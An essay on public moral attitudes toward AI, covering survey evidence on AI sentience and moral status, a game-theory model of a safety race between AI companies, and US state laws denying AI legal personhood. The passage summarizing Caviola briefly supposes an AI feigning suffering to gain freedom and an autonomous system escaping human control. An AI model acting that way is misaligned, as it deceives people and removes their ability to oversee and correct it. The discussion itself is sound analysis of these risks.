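# Public moral attitudes toward AI and their influence on regulation and on coordination between AI companies

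## How public opinion can reach AI companies

Public moral attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are ordinary people's views about what is right or wrong to do to AI systems, with them or about them. Some concern the systems themselves, above all whether a machine could have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake. Others concern how fast people should develop AI, what they may use it for, and who should be in charge. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the earliest from 2014. In the United States, public opinion now leans toward caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

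Relatively few people decide how AI is developed. A handful of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and choose what to build and when to release it. Legislators, regulators and judges decide what those companies may do. The companies also compete, so one that wants to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do. Public opinion can matter only if it influences some of these people enough to change what a company does under competitive pressure.

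### Four kinds of opinion

A single poll on AI often mixes four different things, including beliefs and moral attitudes. A belief is a view about what is true, such as an answer to "Do sentient AIs exist today?" Sentient AIs are those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that of 1,099 American adults asked this question in late 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. A moral attitude is a view about right and wrong, such as whether sentient AIs deserve respect. In the 2021 wave of the same survey series, about 75% agreed that they do (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

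A policy preference is a view about what the rules should be. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. A procedural preference is a view about who should decide and how. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that American voters were split on whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%) should oversee AI, while about one in ten wanted no regulation.

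One of these is easily mistaken for another. In the 2024 survey, only 17% believed that sentient AIs exist, yet 66% backed a ban on developing them. Someone might support that ban out of concern for the machines or out of fear of them, and the percentage doesn't show which. Balara's poll can be misread in a similar way. Eight in ten of the same voters wanted a careful approach to AI, and a member of Congress who reads only that number may wrongly assume that they want that approach to come from Congress.

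One experiment measured people's preferences about the aims of AI rules separately from their preferences about who should make them. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority either to governments or to technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers used people's choices to estimate the effect of each feature. People favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. They favored government over firms, and international over national rules, by roughly a quarter as much. Preferences about who should make the rules also varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Americans had no clear preference between national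 and international rules. Describing the options differently could have changed the size of the gap, but people do seem to agree more about what they want from AI rules than about who should write them.

### Reading a poll on an unfamiliar subject

Most people have never needed a view on machine sentience, but many will give one when surveyed. Dreksler and colleagues recount that when the polling company Ipsos asked about a politician who did not exist, 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about the candidate and another 6% "a fair amount". Answers on a subject like this also depend heavily on exact wording. In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. On a support-or-oppose scale from −2 to 2, the public's average answer was 0.25 when the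 scenario included safeguards and −0.70 when it said there were none. People also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which inflates support on items such as "AI requires regulation". A reversed statement is a useful check. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 71% of people worldwide disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". The tendency to agree would have lowered that figure, so the support for regulation is probably real.

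"Don't know" options matter for the same reason. Only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler, Law and colleagues used had one. Even when people can opt out, the reported level of support depends on how their answers are counted. The 66% support for a ban on sentient AI, for example, excludes everyone who chose "No opinion". If a fifth of a sample had no opinion, support from 53% of the whole sample would be reported as 66%.

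Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and only 18% of the surveys in the database used one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is among the better sources in this respect, with a probability-based panel of about 1,300 adults who answered the same core questions in two waves in 2026. A random sample of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, but that margin covers only chance error, not the error from a panel whose members differ from the public. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two samples, a census-matched one from Ipsos and one from Prolific, an online platform that many researchers use. The results differed on 82% of the items. Support for the ban was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample, and differences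 in age, income, politics or exposure to AI did not reliably account for the gaps. A nine-point difference between panels could easily reverse a result of 52 to 48, though not one of 86 to 9.

### Three channels, and where they break

People can use the democratic channel by voting, lobbying their legislators, putting measures on the ballot or going to court, and the resulting laws and rulings bind companies. The channel can also work between elections because, as Lundgren and Tallberg argue, public preferences affect which options elected officials can credibly pursue. It commonly fails when an issue has low salience, meaning that people hold a view but do not vote on it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's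 future. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. An organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned the poll. That is a reason to be wary of the first finding and to believe the second, which such a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted.

A majority can also lack an organized group to press its case. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, compares this to gun control, where Congress rarely acts even though 56% to 58% of Americans want stricter laws and close to 90% support background checks. Political scientists disagree about how far US policy follows majority opinion, but small, well-funded groups are known to have an advantage over large, scattered ones. The AI laws that have passed usually had organized support. According to Gioino, New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier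 AI developers that Bores co-wrote, needed a coalition of 55 organizations.

In the market and reputational channel, opinion reaches a company through people it depends on. Customers can cancel, employees can refuse a project or resign, and investors can sell. This pressure doesn't require a majority, and a few hundred researchers with scarce skills may worry a frontier company more than a million lukewarm subscribers. But holding an opinion is much easier than acting on it. In Balara's poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI and 48% used it at least monthly, so at least a tenth of all voters must have been doing both. Some of them may have lacked an alternative, since a customer who objects to something that every frontier company does can only give up the technology. Customers also cannot punish companies for most decisions about training and testing, because those decisions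 are made out of public view.

In the procedural channel, a government or company asks the public to advise or decide. It may run a consultation or convene a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. An assembly partly addresses the problem with polls on unfamiliar subjects, because participants have time to learn about the issue. But the organizer usually chooses the question and, unless bound by law or a prior commitment, can ignore the recommendations.

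These channels can influence one another. An assembly's recommendation may become a bill, and a consumer campaign may draw the attention of a legislator who had ignored the polls.

### A race between two companies

Even if public opinion hurts companies that cut corners, whether a company changes course depends partly on its competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety, in which each company gains by investing less in responsible development and moving faster. The table illustrates this with a simple game in which two companies each choose to be careful or to race. It shows one company's payoffs, using invented numbers, and the other company has the same choices and payoffs.

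| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

If its rival is careful, a company gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is therefore each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless and both agree with the public about safety.

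Now add a public penalty *p* that any racing company has to pay. It could be a fine, lost customers or staff who walk out. Racing is now worth 5 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a racing one. There are two comparisons to make:

- Against a careful rival, care is better when 3 > 5 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2.
- Against a racing rival, care is better when 0 > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1.

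If the penalty *p* is below 1, both companies still race, and each earns *p* less. If it is above 2, each company does best by taking care, whatever the other does, so both take care, each gets 3, and neither pays the penalty. This is a form of coordination, because competing companies adopt the same restraint, and it needs no agreement between them.

When *p* is between 1 and 2, the stable outcomes are the two in which one company is careful and the other races. For example, when *p* = 1.5, racing against a careful rival yields 3.5, more than the 3 from both being careful, so each company would gain by racing if the other stayed careful. Racing against a racer yields −0.5, less than the 0 from giving way. There is also an equilibrium in which each company chooses care with probability *p* − 1, here one half, but it is unstable because if one company becomes slightly more likely to race,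 the other does best to give way. Moderate public pressure can therefore produce one careful company and one racer that does very well, and an observer who looked only at the careful company would conclude that the pressure had worked.

The outcome is worse if only one company faces the penalty. Its rival has no reason to stop racing, so any *p* above 1 makes the penalized company choose to be careful while the rival races. The penalized company's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the rival's rises from 1 to 5. A boycott of a single brand penalizes one company in this way, whereas an industry-wide law puts roughly the same *p* on every company, at least in theory. For both companies to be careful whatever the other does, each must face a penalty above 2.

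The relevant *p* is also an expected penalty, so a penalty of 4 with a 40% chance of discovery counts as 1.6, which falls in the middle range. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this chance of discovery with many competitors. With some probability, the public finds out about unsafe development, the product goes unused, and the careful companies share the market. In the two-company table, if customers can switch to a careful company, it would earn more than 0 against a racer, so a smaller penalty would persuade one company to give way. The threshold of 2 would stay the same, because when both companies are careful, neither gains customers who have left a racer. Rewards for care have the same thresholds in this table as penalties for racing, but somebody has to keep providing the rewards once both companies are careful. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive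 Incentives* (2020) studies both tools in a repeated race.

Most obviously, the table leaves out repetition. Real companies choose repeatedly and can answer a rival's move next month. They can also fall behind, which drives unsafe choices in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The payoffs in that experiment also cast doubt on the table's assumption that companies do better when both are careful than when both cut corners. In each round, two companies that cut corners get 2 each, while two careful ones get only 1 each. Being careful can still be better for both because risk builds up over the race. Two companies that are always careful can expect 59 each over the whole race. Two that never are can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not ruin them. These amounts are equal when the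 risk of ruin is about 13%. If the risk is lower, both companies do better by racing, and a public that wants care is asking them to give something up. If it is higher, the public is pushing them toward an outcome they would both prefer. Which side of this threshold real companies think they are on is an empirical question, and they may disagree.

There are usually more than two companies, and they differ in size, money and their leaders' beliefs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the same game to more than two companies. Companies can also spend money on lobbying or advertising to reduce *p*. The table counts only the companies' payoffs, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that consumers sometimes benefit when companies fail to cooperate, as they do from price competition. An agreement between rivals therefore needs more justification than the rivals'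 approval.

### Testing a claim that opinion mattered

Advocates on every side like to say that the public made something happen. Such a claim has to answer four questions, and they are the same for a statute, a company policy, a boycott or a citizens' assembly:

1. Attitude: what did people think, which of the four kinds of opinion was it, and did anyone measure it before the decision?
2. Channel: how did that view reach the person or body that decided?
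3. Decision: what did they actually decide, as opposed to announce or propose?
4. Rival explanation: what else could have produced the same decision?

A policy can be popular without public opinion having caused it. A company may adopt a popular policy because it saves money or because its founders always wanted it. A legislature may pass a popular bill because an industry group drafted it. Officials' statements that they acted on public opinion are weak evidence, since they can cite it for things they had already decided to do. Better evidence comes from timing, from records of what decision-makers worried about, and from comparisons. If opinion was much the same in two states and only one of them acted, opinion alone cannot explain why it did.

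Policy that appears to follow public opinion may instead follow elite opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, and leaned more toward government authority over firms. Legislators and executives mostly come from that group. A law that gives a regulator new powers might therefore reflect the wishes of the general public or only those of the people lawmakers meet. Public opinion can also have no effect on a decision. In the same study, Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, but the researchers judged the US approach, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, the least consistent with public preferences among the major powers.

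## Surveys on whether AI could matter morally, 2021 to 2026

The longest series of surveys on whether Americans think AI could have moral status is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, or AIMS. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes toward animals and digital minds, launched it in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The institute repeated it in spring 2023 and near the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, each time asking a new sample of between 1,099 and 1,344 adults a set of 86 questions. Most of the moral questions concern sentient machines, so someone who regards every existing chatbot as an unfeeling tool can still agree that a sentient one would deserve respect.

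Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that agreement with that view fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% by November 2026, and that support for welfare standards to protect sentient AIs fell from 59% to 51%. Pauketat and colleagues found that support for a global ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and it reached 69% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. The share of people who think some current AI is sentient has hardly changed, from 18% in 2021 to about 17% now.

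With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain a change of more than about four points between two waves. The two falls in moral concern and the rise in support for a ban were well above that. The institute wants people to take the welfare of sentient AIs seriously, so it had no obvious motive to find that moral concern had fallen.

In 2021, public concern for sentient AIs was mostly a matter of principle. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* found that 48% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs belong in the "moral circle", which the questionnaire did not define, and about a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues. Few were willing to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs.

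Users of the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated public support for a ban. Sentience Institute compared their predictions with the 2021 survey results. They predicted 24% support for the ban, less than half the actual figure. They were closer on the share of adults who think AI sentience is possible, with a median guess of 39% against an actual 35%.

### What people expect, and what they would grant

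*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey that asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues the same questions. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation gave the topic only as AI, which should have made the survey less likely to attract mainly people with strong views about machine minds. Nearly four in five of the participating researchers worked in academia, so their answers may not match those of the people who train frontier models. The survey defined subjective experience as having an inner perspective on the world, which includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain.

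The public and the researchers made similar forecasts. The public's median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. The median estimate of the chance that such a system would never exist was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers. Both groups gave a median chance of 60% that humans would recognize subjective experience in a system that had it.

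The researchers also asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers. Some philosophers set a much lower bar, arguing that a realistic possibility is enough to justify precautions. The typical respondent's forecast that any such system would exist in 2034 was less than half the typical threshold. The comparison is rough because the threshold applies to a particular system, but it suggests that most people don't expect to owe AI moral consideration soon.

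On the question of AI sentience, 78% of the public rated the views of technical AI researchers as very or extremely important, 77% those of AI ethics researchers, 73% those of neuroscientists and psychologists, and 54% those of philosophers of mind. Only 33% rated policymakers' views that highly, fewer than the 48% who gave the same weight to what the AI system says about itself. Among AI researchers, 34% gave that weight to an AI system's self-reports.

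People then imagined being confident that a system had subjective experience and said what should follow. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

| The system should… | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| answer for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| receive care and protection, like a pet | 55% | 48% |
| get the same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 43% |
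| have "computing rights", such as updates and energy | 49% | 35% |
| have legal protection from harm | 48% | 57% |
| have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| be free of others' control | 33% | 29% |

Both groups were much more willing to assign duties than rights, and least willing to grant freedom. Surveys going back to 2020 had found much the same order, according to the paper. The 49% for respect is also well below anything in AIMS, probably because the statement specified the same respect that people get, whereas agreeing to "respect" alone commits a respondent to very little.

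When AI systems were stipulated to have subjective experience, 43% of the public agreed that society should protect their welfare for their own sake, compared with 22% without that stipulation. The higher figure is still slightly below the 49% for business corporations and far below the 91% for animals. The result for animals suggests caution about what such answers imply, since 90% of the nationally representative AIMS sample in 2024 ate meat. Eating meat is compatible with wanting some protection for animals, but near-universal concern has evidently not led most people to stop.

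The public and AI researchers disagreed mainly about what to do. Among the public, 66% wanted immediate government regulation of AI with subjective experience, compared with 41% of researchers. The public was also more likely to consider such systems more dangerous than other AI (59% compared with 46%).

The public was also more likely than researchers to think that an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human as a therapist (68% versus 43%) or a judge (61% versus 33%). If people consistently treated such abilities as evidence of experience, belief in sentient AI should have grown as the systems improved, but in AIMS it stayed near 17%. People may be changing which abilities they count as evidence as machines acquire them.

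### Is there a majority for a ban?

A campaigner could cite AIMS to claim that two-thirds of Americans want a ban on sentient AI, while an opponent could cite *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, in which 31% of the public favored a ban and 41% opposed it. The two surveys took place within months of each other.

| | Pauketat and colleagues | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |
|---|---|---|
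| Statement | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." | "Governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience." |
| What the ban covers | The capacity for good and bad experiences | Any perceiving or feeling from a point of view |
| Answer options | Six points with no middle, plus "No opinion", which the percentages leave out | Five points with a middle, plus "I don't know", and the percentages include both |
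| Date | November to December 2024 | May 2024 |
| Sample | 1,099 from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific | 383 from Prolific |
| Agreed | 66% (Ipsos), 57% (Prolific) | 31% |

The surveys' dates explain little of the 35-point gap, because AIMS found majority support for a ban both in 2023 and at the end of 2024. The choice of panel explains about nine points. The May 2024 survey recruited its public sample through Prolific, and support for the ban that AIMS asked about was also lower among Prolific respondents.

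Much of the remaining difference comes from the answer scale. In the May 2024 survey, 21% neither agreed nor disagreed and 7% didn't know. AIMS had no middle option, and its percentages exclude respondents with no opinion. Counting only people who took a side in the May 2024 survey raises support for the ban from 31% to 43%. This assumes that the people in the middle would have split like everyone else. If all of them had leaned toward a ban, support would have been 56%, almost exactly the AIMS result on the same platform. If none had, it would have been 34%. They are unlikely to have all leaned the same way, but some lean toward a ban is plausible because people tend to agree with survey statements.

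That leaves a gap of about 14 points, which another item in the May 2024 survey may explain. When the statement was "AI developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience", 41% of the public agreed and 31% disagreed. That is 57% support among those who took a side, compared with 43% when the statement had governments impose a ban. The AIMS statement doesn't mention governments either, and many people may have read it as "nobody should make this". Two-thirds of respondents wanted regulation now, so they weren't hostile to government action in general, but they seem to have objected to prohibition.

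The definitions could also have mattered, because a ban may appeal more under a definition built around suffering than under one that includes mere perception. The May 2024 respondents also saw a random seven of fourteen statements, some of which favored development, whereas the AIMS statements on bans were all worded in the same direction. The two surveys can't separate these effects from the role of government. I read them together as evidence that in 2024 more Americans opposed than favored building sentient AI, and that fewer wanted the state to forbid it, but not that a majority supported a legal ban.

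Using the 2021 AIMS data, researchers combined support for bans on AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into an index of caution. People who scored high on caution showed no more moral concern for sentient AIs than anyone else, but felt more threatened by AI. Support for a ban on sentience therefore seems to be motivated more by fear than pity, although an index that includes hybrids also reflects a general unease about mixing people with machines.

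### Why did concern fall?

AIMS researchers think people are reacting to a threat. Janet Pauketat, who led the project, told Sentience Institute that people "react against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs" as though such machines had already arrived. Worry about AI rose over the same five years in which moral concern for AI fell. In 2021, people who felt more threatened were also more supportive of keeping AI subservient.

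The timing fits this explanation less well. The 2023 update of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* found a significant rise in perceived threat, but the declines in support for respect and welfare standards were small enough to be due to chance, and moral concern for animal-like companion robots rose. Perhaps the reaction took a few years to set in. The 2024 Prolific sample is a bigger problem for the explanation, because it felt less threatened than the Ipsos sample but also showed less moral concern. If threat were the main thing reducing concern, the less threatened group should have shown more. The two samples differed in many other ways, so this comparison counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it.

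Familiarity is another possible explanation. People who use a chatbot every day to write emails may stop imagining that it has a mind. Respondents in 2023 attributed more emotions and feelings to current AIs than those in 2021 had, but the ratings had dropped back by 2026, even though use had grown enormously. The Prolific sample is also consistent with this explanation, since 64% of its respondents had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample, and a smaller share believed that sentient AIs exist.

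But if perceived feelings are back at their 2021 level, they can't explain why support for respect is 11 points lower than it was then. People who read and watched more about AI expressed more moral concern, not less, and owning an AI device made no significant difference in 2021. Familiarity with AI might still have lowered support by changing what people picture, which the questions don't capture. People may have pictured a robot from a film when they read "sentient AI" in 2021, and a chatbot used at work in 2026.

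The people answering may also have changed. The institute weights its samples to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but not on politics, religion or use of AI. The gaps between the Ipsos and Prolific results show how much the choice of panel can affect answers even after weighting. If the sample had shifted toward the kind of person who joins Prolific, moral concern would have fallen, as it did, but perceived threat and support for a ban would also have fallen, and both rose. Some other shift in the sample remains possible.

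The AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion, so agreement can fall even if nobody who agreed changes their mind. In 2021, people with no opinion made up about 17% of answers to the questions on the treatment of sentient AIs. If that share applied to the question on whether sentient AIs deserve respect, the 75% who agreed were about 62% of the whole sample. If only 3% had no opinion in 2026, the 64% who agreed that year would also be about 62% of the whole sample. The entire fall could then have come from undecided people deciding that sentient AIs don't deserve respect. The share with no opinion in 2026 would show how much of the fall this accounts for.

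All of these explanations could be partly true. AIMS surveys different people in each wave, so its data can't show whether the people who grew more afraid of AI are the ones whose moral concern for it fell. A study that followed the same people over time could show this. An experiment that made a random half of its participants feel threatened by AI could directly test whether fear reduces moral concern.

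### Caviola's case that society will divide

Lucius Caviola, a psychologist and one of the researchers behind the May 2024 survey, thinks that falling or rising averages may matter less than disagreement. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) starts with the risks of misjudging whether machines are sentient. If society treats machines as sentient when they are not, it may waste money and effort on their welfare and restrict useful technology for no one's benefit. People may also give their love or loyalty to machines that don't reciprocate. The gravest risk of this mistake concerns safety. People might oppose aligning an AI's values with human ones because it looks like brainwashing, or grant autonomy to a system that then escapes human control. An AI with bad aims could also pretend to suffer to win more freedom.

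If society makes the opposite mistake and disregards AI systems that are sentient, it could cause suffering on a vast scale, because companies could run billions of copies of them. Companies might make these systems work without rest, or alter their memories and preferences without their consent. Avoiding each error calls for opposite policies, and governments have no agreed test for which one they are making.

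Caviola describes three ways opinion could develop. Skepticism could persist, partly because granting rights would be economically costly. Acceptance could spread gradually as people befriend AIs. Or society could enter a long period of confusion and dispute, in which AI sentience might become as partisan as abortion. He considers large-scale violence unlikely. His later chapter, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, argues that deep disagreement is the likely outcome.

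Laypeople and experts could disagree about whether the same machine has a mind, partly because they judge by different evidence. Laypeople go by faces, voices and behavior. Experts have reason to distrust these cues in a system trained to imitate humans, and to look at its internal workings instead. Experts may also disagree with each other, as theories of consciousness are multiplying. In a study by Ladak and Caviola, 44% of people thought that AI could never have feelings, 25% thought it possible and 31% were unsure.

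Some of Caviola's own evidence, however, suggests lasting skepticism. In the same study, participants imagined Emma, a colleague in the year 2200 who seems entirely human on a video call but turns out to be an AI. They were told that experts all agreed Emma had real feelings, but 70% still attributed more sentience to an ant. Imagining a year of regular contact, a human-like robot body or an exact digital copy of a human brain raised Emma's ratings only slightly. In another experiment, people played a game in which they could earn more money by "harming" a chatbot, which responded by describing its pain and begging them to stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 after it.

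Caviola replies that we may learn little about real attachments from short or imaginary encounters. That is fair, but the forecast of division then depends on a change that these experiments haven't detected.

The AIMS trend counts against gradual acceptance, at least so far. Support for treating sentient AI systems well fell between 2021 and 2026, even as AI systems became far more capable and human-like. Whether the trend supports persistent skepticism or division depends on the survey question. The public nearly agrees on control, with 85% in favor of subservience, but has moved from a clear majority for welfare standards to an almost even split. A legislator who wants to deny AI legal personhood and one who wants to protect sentient machines could both cite the same survey.

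An even split is more likely to produce conflict when people hold their views strongly, as many did in the May 2024 survey. In that survey, 28% of the public strongly agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm, and 18% strongly disagreed. People with strong opinions may still not vote or protest over them, and AI welfare ranked low as a social issue in 2021. But a committed minority could matter more than the average. The 17% who think that some AI is already sentient would amount to more than 40 million American adults, though some of them probably answered carelessly. The percentage also doesn't measure how many have formed the kind of bond that Caviola expects to drive a campaign for AI rights.

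Nearly all of this evidence on public opinion is American. Caviola cites a 2008 study by Haslam and colleagues in which people in Australia, China and Italy all ranked robots near the bottom for emotion, but it predates modern chatbots by more than a decade. The AI researchers in the May 2024 survey were more international, with a third living in Europe and 18% in Asia. Two-thirds of all the researchers surveyed opposed a government ban. Caviola warns that countries such as the United States and China could adopt conflicting policies on the treatment of AI. A ban in only one of them would restrain that country's companies but not their foreign rivals.

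## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Legal personhood, which companies and cities have, is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. No AI system has it, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found no court that had granted it to one. The closest case was Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that a robot named Sophia had become a citizen, which was probably a publicity stunt. Legislators in twelve American states have nevertheless introduced bills to rule out AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four states have enacted one. The table shows those four laws and the main bills elsewhere.

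| State | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | Law since 2023, without its original ban |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Personhood ban | Law by September 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Personhood ban | Passed the House in March 2026, not law by September |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Similar bills | Pending in June 2026 |
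| Wisconsin | Assembly Bill 959 | Not enacted |
| Kentucky | Proposal by Rep. Adrielle Camuel | Announced in September 2026 |

The list of pending bills comes from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Most of the legislatures considering these bills meet only in the first half of the year, so a bill that had not passed by June will probably have to be reintroduced in 2027.

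### What the laws forbid

Idaho's statute denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" such as rivers. It does not define personhood. It is in the part of the state code on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, so its most direct effect is probably to stop anyone from suing in the name of a chatbot or a river. A second sentence in the statute protects the status of companies and municipalities. The first draft lacked that sentence and the word "nonhuman", so it would arguably have denied personhood to corporations and, because humans are animals, to humans as well.

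In Utah, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories, which include weather and astronomical objects. The rule binds courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature, but not private firms. It covers the rights and duties of any kind of legal person, so an AI system in Utah can have neither the status of a human nor the more limited status of a company. The ban on recognizing personhood avoids a possible gap in Idaho's law, which bars only granting it. Lawyers commonly hold that a state creates companies but merely recognizes that human beings are persons, so an advocate in Idaho could argue that a court that recognized a conscious machine as a person had not "granted" it personhood.

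North Dakota's law gives a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. A later statute can usually define the word differently for its own purposes. The original bill contained a ban on AI personhood, but legislators removed it, as Liebman points out. North Dakota nevertheless often appears on lists of bans, and Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described its law as one.

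Ohio's bill goes further than any of these. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online commentary, quotes text that would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. The bill would thus settle by statute whether AI systems are sentient, which is a question of fact. Kentucky's proposal is narrower. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that it would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability.

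### What drove them

No sponsor cited opinion data in Liebman's account of the Idaho and Utah hearings or in the reported remarks from North Dakota, Oklahoma and Kentucky. The only poll in Liebman's account of the hearings came from an opponent of the Utah bill. Sadie Braddock, a master's student, told a House committee that 60% of Utahns at least somewhat supported protecting the Great Salt Lake by giving rights to nature. She and five other residents spoke against the bill, which the committee approved overwhelmingly.

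The early sponsors worried more about legal personhood for rivers and animals than for machines. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because animal personhood could hurt its business. When asked whether anyone was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho, she said no and called the bill "proactive". Her main example about machines was a planned Texas brothel whose robots were supposedly going to get workers' rights. Liebman regards the sponsors' stories of this kind as apocryphal. In Utah, Walt Brooks got the idea from a constituent and laughed at it at first. His examples were a Brazilian river, a zoo elephant and dairy cows. Liebman directs an animal-law program and opposes these laws, but his account of the hearings is based on recordings.

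Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's law, had a different motive. In Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, he said that groups like the World Economic Forum were pushing to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures.

Public feeling is a more plausible influence on the newer bills, which deal only with AI. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and public confusion about whether these systems are sentient, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. These are impressions of what people think, but polling points the same way. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool and 11% thought advanced systems should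 eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. However, that poll came three months after Oklahoma's House voted, and surveys about sentient machines have more mixed results.

The wide margins are hard to interpret because they could reflect either popular support or a lack of lobbying against the bills. Among members who voted, support was 75% in Idaho's House and 86% in its Senate, 84% in Utah's House and 76% in its Senate, and 98% (94 to 2) in Oklahoma's House. Oklahoma's bill may have drawn less opposition because it leaves out rivers and animals. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a review by critics of these bills, found almost no organized opposition and little input from experts.

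*Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a proposal whose only aim is to stop people from using AI to escape liability. The Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills also provide that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for a harm, which leaves the responsibility with people and companies. Companies have given legislators some reason to worry that AI will be used to escape liability. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that it provided a service, so product-liability law did not apply. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument.

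Neither argument depended on the chatbot being a person, so a personhood ban would not have blocked them. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 addresses the problem much more directly. It would treat chatbots as consumer products, and a provider could be liable for injury to a user even if it had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill follows a model bill from three advocacy groups. A personhood ban is an odd choice for a legislator concerned mainly with liability, unless the text has already been drafted.

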